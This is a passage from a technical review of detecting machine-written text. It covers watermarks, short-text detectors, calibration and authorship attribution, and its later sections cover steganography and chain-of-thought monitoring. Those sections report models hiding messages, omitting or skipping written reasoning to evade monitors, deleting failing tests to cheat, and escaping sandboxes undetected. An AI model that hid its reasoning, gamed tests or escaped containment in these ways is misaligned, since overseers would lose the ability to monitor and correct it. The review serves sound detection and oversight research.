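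The software always picked the most probable token after applying each watermark, so the SynthID-Text figures may not apply to normal use, where the software draws tokens at random.

WaterMod's perfect score on mathematics may owe little to the key. In predictable text, the top token is nearly always green, so the test largely counts how often the text matches the model's first choice. Unmarked output from the same model would also match it, so the test might flag that output as marked. Park and colleagues couldn't have found this problem because they compared marked output only with human text. Predictable human code could also contain many green tokens, so a tester can't calculate the false-positive rate by assuming that half of the tokens in unmarked text are green.

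### Marking whole outputs

Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, argue that token-level methods miss much of the choice available in a complete answer. Their method, SeqMark, marks the meaning of a whole sentence or function:

1. The software generates about 50 likely answers to the prompt.
2. An encoder, a neural network that represents meaning as a list of numbers, converts each answer to a point in space.
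3. The software subtracts the average of these points, which spreads similar answers apart.
4. A secret key divides the space into accepted and rejected regions.
5. The software generates answers until one falls in an accepted region.

SemStamp, an earlier method, omits the third step. Good answers to a narrow question are so similar that they often all land in one region. If the key rejects that region, the software must output a bad answer or leave the answer unmarked.

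The table gives results for CodeLlama-7B on MBPP. The false-positive rates follow from the precision the paper reports, assuming equal numbers of watermarked and human-written functions.

| Watermark | Pass rate | Power | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | – | – |
| Green list | 15.0% | 31.0% | 4% |
| SWEET | 33.2% | 62.3% | 16% |
| SemStamp | 34.2% | 71.8% | 36% |
| SeqMark | 33.6% | 86.0% | 27% |

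SeqMark barely affects the pass rate, but it wrongly flags about a quarter of human functions, so its higher power doesn't show that it beats SWEET at the same false-positive rate. Testing a single function gives only a yes or no, and a yes is about three times as likely for a marked function as for a human one. When Le and colleagues combined functions in groups of 30, SeqMark detected every marked group at a 1% false-positive rate. The green list detected only 8% of marked groups, which is hard to reconcile with its results on single functions, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

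The tester must also recreate the sampled answers to find their average, which requires the model, the prompt and the same random numbers. A faster version predicts the average from the prompt instead, but it was less accurate in tests on translations.

### Does token entropy understate the choice in a whole answer?

Le and colleagues argue that adding up token entropies along one generated answer tends to underestimate the entropy over all possible answers. This can be true of a typical answer, but not on average, because the average of these sums equals that entropy.

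Suppose a model gives a fixed short answer 90% of the time and otherwise writes a long function with 20 nats of entropy. The total entropy is about 2.3 nats, but someone who sees only the short answer measures 0.3. The other 2 nats come from the long functions and can't help anyone detect a mark in the short answer.

Whole-answer marking can still use the available entropy more efficiently, because it chooses between complete answers and can use any difference between them, such as a different algorithm or sentence structure. This helps most when a task has many good solutions. SWEET ignores small amounts of uncertainty that may add up over many tokens, and a green list has no effect when the plausible tokens share a colour. On translations of paragraphs with eight to ten sentences, SeqMark detected every marked text at a 1% false-positive rate, while the green list detected 11% and SWEET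 10%.

Subtracting the average of 50 sampled answers can't help with a one-line fix. If the only correct repair is to change `<` to `<=`, and the model writes it 99% of the time, almost all the samples are identical, so subtracting their average leaves nothing to separate. If the key rejects the region that contains the right answer, the software must leave the fix unmarked or write a wrong one. No watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can flag more than about 1% of these fixes at a 1% false-positive rate.

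### Renaming, reformatting and deleting comments

Variable names hold much of the watermark in code, and a programmer can change them without affecting what the program does. In a green-list watermark, renaming a variable replaces a marked token and also changes the green list for the next token. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in marked MBPP functions, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8. When Huang, Su and colleagues renamed half of the variables, BRWD caught 14.8% of marked functions and EWD caught 15.9%, both at a 1% false-positive rate.

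Comments are even easier to remove. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *CODE ACROSTIC* that deleting comments greatly weakens existing code watermarks. Their method uses a list of cue words to find the less predictable parts of the code and places the mark there. An automatic formatter may also weaken a green-list mark, because changes to spaces and line breaks can alter the lists for the tokens that follow.

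These edits can make code look more human or more AI-written to detectors that don't use a key. Random variable names make AI-written code less predictable, so a zero-shot detector is more likely to classify it as human. A formatter that gives human code a standard layout may have the opposite effect.

### Detecting code without a key

Short functions give these detectors very little evidence. Lee and colleagues tested four zero-shot detectors and two trained classifiers on the Python function tasks. No AUROC exceeded 0.61, and power never exceeded 17% at a false-positive rate below 5%. On the longer ClassEval classes, GPTZero reached an AUROC of 0.885 and a power of 80%. A different version of the model wrote the classes, so length may not explain the whole improvement.

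Longer code samples help only some detectors. *Droid* (2025) cut code samples to different lengths and found that several existing detectors did best on short snippets, probably because their training data consisted mainly of single functions. The paper's own detector, DroidDetect, improved with longer code.

More code also doesn't help detectors if human and machine code score the same on average. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared probable AI code with similar human code on 77 measures and found no large practical differences. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 2,541 human files and 11,773 files written or changed by models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Six zero-shot detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, averaged less than 1% power at a 1% false-positive rate,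 which is no better than guessing. For many of the files, one model had described a human program and another had written a new version from the description alone. The resulting code was not reliably more predictable than human code, so the usual assumption behind zero-shot detection failed.

Trained classifiers did better, with an average power of 13% to 36%. Xu and colleagues' detector reached 48%. It uses two versions of a code model, one trained on AI-written code and the other on human-written code, and compares the probabilities they give to each token. With a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

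Files with mixed authorship were much harder to classify. The best existing classifier had AUROCs of about 0.95 on files that a model had written from scratch, but only 0.65 and 0.57 on human files in which a model had edited or filled in parts. The human code dilutes the average score, so if a model wrote one line in twenty, the average moves only a twentieth as far and the minimum-length formula requires about 400 times as much text. The model also copies the names and layout of the surrounding code, so its lines provide less evidence than they would in a new file.

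## Experiments: zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers on short passages

Testers often set a detector's threshold on human passages of several hundred tokens, but many of the texts people want to check are shorter, such as posts, reviews or brief answers. Janga and Zhan measured how such a threshold performs as passages get shorter. They tested three zero-shot detectors: Binoculars, average log-likelihood and log-rank, which replaces each token's probability with its position in the model's list of likely next tokens. Binoculars used probabilities from two Falcon-7B models, and the other two detectors used the older GPT-2.

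The human passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, all written before chat models were publicly available. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, wrote passages on the same topics. The researchers cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens.

### Threshold drift

Suppose the tester sets a threshold on human passages of n₀ tokens, so that a share α of them exceed it. If a detector averages token scores, this threshold lies z(α)σ₀/√n₀ above the human average. Passages of n tokens have a standard deviation of σ₀/√n, so the same threshold now lies only z(α)√(n/n₀) standard deviations above the average. If the average itself stays the same, the false-positive rate becomes

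α(n) = 1 − Φ(z(α) √(n/n₀)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average.

For a 1% false-positive rate, z(α) is 2.33. If the tester sets the threshold at 200 tokens and applies it at 50, the standard deviation of the human scores doubles. The threshold is then 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human passages exceed it. At 10 tokens, 30% exceed it. Correlation between neighbouring tokens doesn't change these rates, because it increases the standard deviation by the same factor at each length.

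The false positive rate rises by a larger factor on shorter passages when the threshold is stricter. A threshold that flags one human text in 10,000 at 200 tokens would flag about 3% of human texts at 50 tokens, more than 300 times as many.

Drift can also make a detector look better than it is. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan, a threshold set for 1% false positives at 200 tokens caught 52.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, but it also flagged 29.5% of human texts. When the threshold was reset to give 1% false positives at 10 tokens, it caught only 4.3% of machine texts. An evaluation that reports only the share of machine texts caught would not show the increase in false positives.

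### Why Binoculars and log-likelihood drift in opposite directions

The formula works only if human text has the same average score at every length. This holds for Binoculars, whose human average was 0.899 throughout, but not for log-likelihood. The average human token had a log-probability of −5.48 in 10-token passages and −3.46 in 200-token passages, probably because a model has little context for predicting the first words. Binoculars divides by the cross-perplexity, which should also be high when there is little context, so the effect largely cancels out.

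The table shows false-positive rates for thresholds that Janga and Zhan set at 200 tokens for a nominal rate of 5%. The second column gives the formula's prediction for a stable human average.

| Tokens | Predicted | Binoculars | Log-likelihood | Log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 12.2% | 19.1% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 20.5% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 26.2% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
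| 20 | 30.1% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 35.7% | 29.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Log-likelihood produces fewer false positives on short text, but it also misses almost all machine passages. Based on the fitted bell curves, its 200-token threshold is about −2.77. At 10 tokens, human passages average −5.48 and machine passages −5.35, so both almost always fall below the threshold. By this calculation, log-likelihood would catch only about 1% of the machine passages.

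The Binoculars figures don't follow the formula exactly. The detector's scores for human text are skewed rather than bell-shaped, and its false-positive rate is higher at 100 tokens than at 50. A change of genre may be partly responsible. Only 102 of the news articles had 200 tokens, so the threshold came almost entirely from Wikipedia and reviews, while news made up a third of the shorter passages.

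Binoculars also produces more false positives on shorter passages in Kazakh. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, set thresholds for 1% false positives on human passages, mostly 120 to 320 words long. With three different pairs of scoring models, Binoculars flagged 0.8% to 1.4% of new human passages at full length and 3.0% to 4.8% of passages cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate should change less with length, because it divides its score by the expected spread for a text of that length. With three of five scoring models, its false-positive rate at 50 words stayed at or below 1%, but with the other two it rose to 2.8% and 3.6%.

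### Power from 10 to 200 tokens

Janga and Zhan set a separate threshold at each passage length to measure power fairly. The table shows the share of machine passages that each detector caught at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

| Tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood | Log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 15.7% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
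| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 37.0% |

On 10-token passages, log-likelihood and log-rank do no better than random flagging. On 50-token passages, Binoculars catches about one in five of those written by a machine. If 5% of posts were machine-written, fewer than one in five of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

These averages combine very different results across genres and generators. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 85% of machine-written reviews but only 34% of encyclopedia passages. Log-likelihood did better on encyclopedia passages (46%) than on reviews (26%), and it caught 61% of Llama's passages but only 12% of Mistral's. Almost none of the 200-token passages were news, which slightly raised Binoculars' average. With equal shares of the three genres, its power would be about 54% instead of 59%.

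Using the scores at 200 tokens, the minimum-length formula gives a rough estimate that log-likelihood needs about 1,100 tokens for 80% power at the same false-positive rate. Using the scores at 10 tokens would give about 6,000, because the formula assumes that average token scores don't change with length.

### Calibrating by length and withholding a verdict

Janga and Zhan correct the drift by comparing each text only with human passages of the same length. If m human passages are available, the p-value of a text is

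p = (1 + number of human passages that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

With 99 human passages and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the tester flags a text if at most four of the passages score at least as high. If the new text is also human and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and being flagged, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Statisticians call this conformal calibration.

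Janga and Zhan repeated the procedure on 300 random splits of their data. For every detector and length, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.1%. In a single split, the rate typically differed from the average by about 1.7 percentage points, and it varied more when fewer human passages were used for calibration. When they calibrated the log-likelihood detector on 100 human passages of 50 tokens each, the false-positive rate ranged from 1.9% to 9.8% in 95% of trials. With 1,500 passages, it ranged from 4.3% to 6.0%.

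The length groups must also be narrow. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues calibrates within length intervals 100 units wide by default. To approximate such an interval, Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens. Binoculars then flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

Calibration controls false positives but doesn't make short texts easier to detect, so Janga and Zhan add a rule for withholding a verdict. For each length, they estimate the detector's power on sample machine passages. If the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval is below a chosen minimum, the system reports too little evidence at that length. This decision doesn't depend on the score of the text being tested, so it doesn't affect the guarantee on false positives.

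With a minimum power of 80%, the rule allowed no verdicts from any of the three detectors at any of the six lengths. With a minimum of 50%, it allowed only Binoculars at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, it allowed all three detectors at 200 tokens but none at 100. These decisions depend on which models wrote the sample passages. A tester who sampled only Mistral's output would probably have rejected log-likelihood even at 200 tokens with the 30% minimum.

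### Experiments in which short passages fare better

Some trained classifiers do much better. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains simple classifiers, called linear probes, on Llama-3-8B's internal representations of texts. These representations are long lists of numbers, and a probe adds up the numbers at a text's last token using learned weights. One version trains a probe on each of the model's layers and averages their scores.

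They compared the probes with a RoBERTa classifier on scientific writing from arXiv, a repository of research papers. They trained each classifier separately for each text length. The last column below converts the probe's AUROC into power, assuming that human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Characters | AUROC, probe | AUROC, RoBERTa | Estimated power of the probe at 5% false positives |
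|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.823 | 0.883 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 59% |
| 125 | 0.966 | 0.926 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 97% |
| 400 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 99% |

Two hundred characters of English is about 40 to 50 tokens. At that length, Binoculars detected roughly a fifth of the passages in the other experiment. The drop in RoBERTa's score between 100 and 125 characters suggests that random variation between training runs also affects these figures.

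Commercial classifiers can also work on short passages. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier. Pangram's error rates on both human and machine text stayed close to zero, even for passages of 50 words or fewer.

An experiment with student essays supports Janga and Zhan instead. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, shortened essays in steps from about 300 words to 50, cutting only at the ends of sentences. All four detectors they tested got worse. Ghostbuster, a classifier that uses token probabilities and hand-designed features, declined most. RoBERTa declined least and was the best of the four on the shortest texts, but its performance there was still very limited.

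### Why the results disagree

One reason is that Janga and Zhan tested only zero-shot scores, whereas a trained classifier can use anything that separates its examples, including a frequently used opening phrase. The arXiv texts did contain differences that a classifier could use. By Sadasivan and colleagues' upper bound on AUROC, an AUROC of 0.85 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.45 between the human and machine texts in the test, even at 25 characters.

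This evidence may reflect how the researchers collected the texts more than who wrote them. In Ozaman's Kazakh data, for example, a simple classifier that used only 23 surface statistics, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths, reached an AUROC of 0.979. But the human texts were excerpts from published pages, while the machine texts were complete compositions. Digits also appeared in 86% of the human passages and only 28% of the machine passages. A student's short answer might not differ from machine text in completeness or use of digits.

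Classifiers lose accuracy when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts. At full length, the RoBERTa classifier of Quaremba and colleagues had an AUROC of 1.000 on news when it was also trained on news. When it was trained on examples from scientific papers, Reddit posts or restaurant and business reviews, its average AUROC on news fell to 0.778, compared with 0.944 for the linear probes. The character-length experiment didn't include this change of source, so its results describe a classifier trained and tested on the same genre.

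*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in classifiers that use linguistic features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The features that best separated human and machine text within one dataset were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting and text length. One of the two training datasets contained mostly long, narrative texts, and the other contained shorter, informational ones. A classifier trained on the first could learn values typical of long texts that don't apply to short ones.

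A detector's measured power also depends on which texts count as acceptable. In their length experiment, Gehring and Paaßen counted human essays as acceptable even if a model had corrected or rewritten them, because many universities allow such help. Fast-DetectGPT then had a power of 55% on full-length essays at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 74% when only wholly human essays counted as acceptable. The essay detectors therefore had a harder task than the arXiv classifiers, even on full-length texts.

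Results can also depend on which models generated the text. On the same essays, Fast-DetectGPT caught 75% of unacceptable texts when Llama-3.3 produced the machine-written and edited essays, and 69% when GPT-4o-mini did. When the test combined both models' essays, it caught only 55%. A detector that works well on one model's short answers may therefore do worse on answers from a mixture of models.

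A detector with a high AUROC can still have low power at a strict threshold. For the probe at 25 characters, the estimated power is about 20% at a 1% false-positive rate. The highest figures in these studies show what detectors can achieve when the genre and likely generators are known, and they don't transfer to an anonymous post from an unfamiliar source.

### Who bears the errors

A trained classifier doesn't usually average token scores, so the drift formula doesn't apply to it. But it can learn that short texts tend to come from machines. Ozaman found this problem in mDeBERTa, a multilingual classifier he trained on Kazakh text. Machine passages in his data had a median length of 153 words, compared with 175 for human ones, and 18.5% of machine passages were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human ones.

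At its default threshold, the classifier flagged 7.6% of human passages as AI-written at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to 50 words. When Ozaman added the output of two Kazakh-built models to the training data, the rate at 50 words rose to 82.2%. For one of those models, Sherkala, 64% of the passages were under 120 words, which strengthened the link between short text and machine authorship in the training data.

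He reduced the problem by cutting half of the human training passages to lengths typical of machine output and including some short excerpts from both groups. For a version of the classifier trained to handle different alphabets, this lowered the false-positive rate at 50 words from 26.9% to 13.2% at the default threshold. The next table shows the results for different thresholds and training methods.

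| Kazakh classifier | False positives, full length | False positives, 50 words | Power, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 99.5% |
| Threshold set for 1% on full-length human text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Same target, with training on different alphabets | 0.8% | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| Same, with length matching | 1.9% | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Same, with a separate threshold for each length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 67.3% |

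The length-specific thresholds accounted for most of the improvement. Used without length matching, they gave 1.5% false positives and 79.4% power at 50 words. The 50-word tests used only 394 human excerpts, so a false-positive rate of 1.3% represents five excerpts. Ozaman later checked 52 of the human passages, judged only 33 valid, and found many of the others broken or truncated, so the rates may not match those for clean student writing.

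Public detectors trained on English were unreliable on Kazakh passages written by humans. Fakespot's detector flagged 25.5% of them as AI output at full length and 87.6% at 50 words, while TMR flagged 81.4% at full length and only 14.2% at 50 words. Shortening a text can therefore raise or lower a classifier's false-positive rate.

Writing style can shift the errors just as unpredictably. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. Across 13 detectors, false-positive rates on human writing ranged from 0% to 100%. The editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', so a single adjustment for non-native writing would improve some detectors and make others worse.

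Calibration by length doesn't protect every group of writers either. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that Janga and Zhan set for all three human sources together flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. The average was close to 5%, but most of the wrongly flagged passages came from Wikipedia. Janga and Zhan say that non-native writers would need their own calibration and test, and advise against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

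### Frontier models as detectors and as judges of authorship

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text about as well as a specialised classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as the specialised classifier Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none. But documents in the full collection averaged 751 words, so these rates may not hold for a 50-word post. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, which also contributed credits to the project.

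The researchers then asked models to name the human author of a text, without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. The test included 206 recent short stories and novel excerpts, from 181 to 20,947 words long. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the author for 4 of 29 stories under 500 words (13.8%) and 13 of 30 over 4,000 words (43.3%). With so few stories, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 4% to 32% and 25% to 63%.

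The author's fame also has a large effect. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book-review site Goodreads, and of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. If the longer stories tended to come from better-known writers, length would explain less of the difference between long and short stories. The model also named the writers of 68% of ordinary peer reviews and 31% of much shorter summary reviews, but all the summaries came from two people, so that difference may also reflect who wrote them.

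A model can still identify the author of a short text if it has learned that person's writing well. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments. Its success rate was 2% for people with no other activity in the same forum over the previous year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts and comments there. Unlike a zero-shot detector, the model can combine writing style with information about a person's interests and earlier work. It named the reviewer for 80% of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that didn't.

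The models also report a confidence level with their answers, so users can disregard low-confidence answers. Overall, 27% of Fable 5.2's answers on the recent public texts were correct. It reported a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct.

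## Experiments: hidden messages and written reasoning

Steganalysis experiments usually give the tester a large labelled sample of texts with and without hidden messages, all from the same model. Overseers rarely have such a sample, but even with one, trained detectors do poorly on short texts, and they do little better than guessing when the hiding method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

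### Detection at 25 and 100 tokens

Few experiments compare text lengths directly. *OD-Stega* (Huang, Just and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on texts of 25 tokens, then retrained detectors for texts of 100 tokens. The three were FCN, a small neural network from 2019; SESY, a larger one from 2021; and GS-Llama, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task. The training data contained 200 texts with hidden messages at each of ten levels of distortion, plus 4,000 ordinary texts from the same two models, Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL. Each level limited how far the token probabilities could move, in proportion to the token's entropy. In one version of the test, the relative entropy per token ranged from 1% to 10% of the entropy.

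In that version, all three detectors missed more than half of the 25-token texts with hidden messages when distortion was below 1%. SESY and GS-Llama exceeded 70% accuracy only when distortion was above 5%, and FCN struggled to reach 70% even at 10%. The researchers found accuracy only slightly higher at 100 tokens. They also asked GPT-4, without training it for the task, whether the texts seemed human. It rated the 100-token texts as less natural than the 25-token ones, and the difference grew as distortion increased.

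If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a power of only 10% at a 1% false-positive rate. If each token also adds the same evidence, four times as much text should raise accuracy to 85% and power to 41%. A slight improvement suggests that the detectors did not use some of the extra evidence.

The detectors probably missed much of the evidence at 25 tokens too. If a token has 2 nats of entropy on average, a distortion of 5% provides 0.1 nats of evidence per token. An ideal test would have 2.5 nats of evidence after 25 tokens, for an accuracy of roughly 87%, and 10 nats after 100 tokens, for an accuracy of about 99%. But an ideal test needs the model's exact probabilities, and these detectors had to learn the difference from examples.

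### Near-chance results on longer texts

If hiding a message causes no distortion, more text should not make the message easier to detect, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Huang, Just and colleagues trained GS-Llama on 500 ordinary texts and 500 with messages hidden at zero distortion. It then classified 49.8% of another 1,000 texts correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing.

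Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, obtained similar results with texts of up to 800 tokens. They tested eight hiding methods on three models of about 7 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama3. For each combination of method and model, they used 1,000 texts with hidden messages and 1,000 ordinary texts from the same model. They trained the detector, TS-CSW, on three fifths of these texts and used one fifth for the final test. Its F1 scores were between 50.1% and 55.3%.

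F1 combines precision and power in a single number. On a balanced test set, flagging half the texts at random gives an F1 of 50%, flagging 62% at random gives 55%, and flagging all of them gives 67%. Even the highest F1 in this experiment therefore does not prove detection.

In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three neural detectors on output from a diffusion language model. They generated 1,000 pairs of texts for film reviews and for web text, with one ordinary text and one carrying a hidden message in each pair. The detectors' error rates ranged from 49.0% to 50.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

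These results are weaker evidence of security than they appear, because the detectors are old. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 steganalysis methods and found that the five most often used to evaluate hiding methods, including FCN and TS-CSW, date from 2019 and 2020. Detectors based on large language models are recent and little studied.

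Results for Meteor, one of the eight methods Pang and Bai tested, show how much such a detector can miss. At the rate Yan and Murawaki measured for Meteor's unsorted version on GPT-2, an 800-token text would give an ideal tester 23 nats, five times what a 1% false-positive rate requires. The newer models have less entropy, so the distortion may be smaller, but even a tenth as much would give 2.3 nats. TS-CSW's F1 scores for the unsorted version were only about 53% to 54%.

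Group, another method in the experiment, produced text with an average perplexity 14% to 28% higher than ordinary text from the same models. The higher average could reflect a real distortion or a few unusual texts. The detector's F1 scores for Group were also between 52% and 56%, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Small test sets also make weak signals hard to detect. With 1,000 test texts, measured accuracy can differ from the true value by about three percentage points, so a detector with a true accuracy of 52% would be hard to distinguish from guessing. But if one sender hid a message in every text and the detector's errors were independent, averaging its scores over 1,000 texts would detect the sender about 80% of the time, with a 1% false-positive rate. For methods with no distortion, the mathematical proof of security is better evidence than these experiments, which mainly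 check that the software works as intended.

### Small messages and individual senders

The size of a hidden message can affect detection more than the length of the text. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested texts of about 64 and 256 tokens with a detector trained on output from the same two models but on other topics. The detector caught 51 of 104 texts with larger messages but only one of 104 with messages of a few bits, and it wrongly flagged one of 104 ordinary texts.

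Knowing the sender can help detect hidden messages. *UP4LS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) built profiles of social media users from attributes such as writing habits and added them to existing detectors. The profiles improved detection most when few of the texts contained hidden messages. This method uses a sender's history to judge each text rather than adding up evidence over many texts, and it depends on having a profile of how that person normally writes.

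### Why overseers lack a reference sample

An overseer who suspects that an AI model is hiding information in its reasoning has no equivalent profile of normal reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) explains that collecting one is circular, because the overseer must already know which texts contain hidden information in order to assemble a sample without it. Normal reasoning also differs between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not suit another.

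Odd wording is not a reliable sign of hidden content. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes used words strangely in its reasoning, and researchers couldn't tell whether this was an attempt to encode something or a harmless result of training. Reasoning with hidden content can also look entirely normal.

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a text enables its reader to do. They compare a receiver, who may be able to decode hidden content, with a "sentinel" of similar ability who can't. Each attempts the same task with and without the text. The "steganographic gap" is

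Δ = (receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text).

Suppose both agents solve 40% of problems without the text. With it, the receiver solves 80% and the sentinel 50%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Three quarters of the useful information in the text is available only to the receiver. In controlled experiments, the gap varied with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor.

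This method can work even when the text is statistically identical to innocent output, because the evidence comes from behaviour. The amount of evidence depends on the number of tasks, not tokens. In the example, about 64 problems per agent would distinguish success rates of 80% and 50%, with 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate. Distinguishing 55% from 50% would take about 2,600 per agent. The method also needs a suitable sentinel and a task for which the hidden information is useful. A message that matters only in some later situation produces no gap in performance.

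### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

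This kind of monitor can detect cheating from one short statement, without adding up small differences in token probabilities. Suppose a model is supposed to repair a program and writes, in fewer than 20 tokens, "I can't find the bug, so I'll delete the failing test." If such statements appear in 30% of runs in which the model cheats and in one in 10,000 honest runs, one of them provides ln 3,000, or about 8 nats, of evidence of cheating, while another thousand tokens about file names may add none.

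Longer reasoning can still help a monitor detect a model's plan because it gives the model more opportunities to reveal it. If each step had an independent 5% chance of revealing the plan, 20 steps would reveal it 64% of the time and 60 steps 95% of the time. In OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model set to reason for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but this took more computation.

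Longer reasoning also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags one page in 1,000 would flag about 10% of innocent 100-page transcripts if its errors were independent. To flag only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one page in 10,000.

### Reasoning that models omit or leave unwritten

Longer reasoning doesn't help detection if a model can leave out the incriminating part. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little ability to control what their reasoning showed. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.

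AISI's tests in December showed the same trend. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to. This remained hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words, so monitoring long reasoning still offers some protection. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't measure how often models omit things in ordinary use.

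A model may also solve a problem without writing any reasoning. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, estimating their difficulty by how long strong competition students would need. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take these students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI's November research links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and some changes in model architecture also help. OpenAI calls silent reasoning and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored, but expects improvement in both abilities to make more capable models harder to monitor.

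This limit differs from the statistical one. More text of the same kind eventually gives a watermark test enough evidence, but it doesn't help a reasoning monitor if the relevant thought never appears in the text. The monitor depends on the task being hard enough that the model must write its plan down. A plan that would take a person five minutes to work out may now leave no written trace, even in a long transcript.

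Monitors can fall back on the model's actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

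### What a clean result is worth

If a monitor raises no flag, the remaining probability of misbehaviour depends on its power. With a prior probability π, power w and false-positive rate α, that probability is

π(1 − w) / (π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − α)).

The table assumes that 10% of outputs contain a hidden message, or that 10% of runs involve misbehaviour, and that the monitor has a 1% false-positive rate.

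| Power of the monitor | Probability of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

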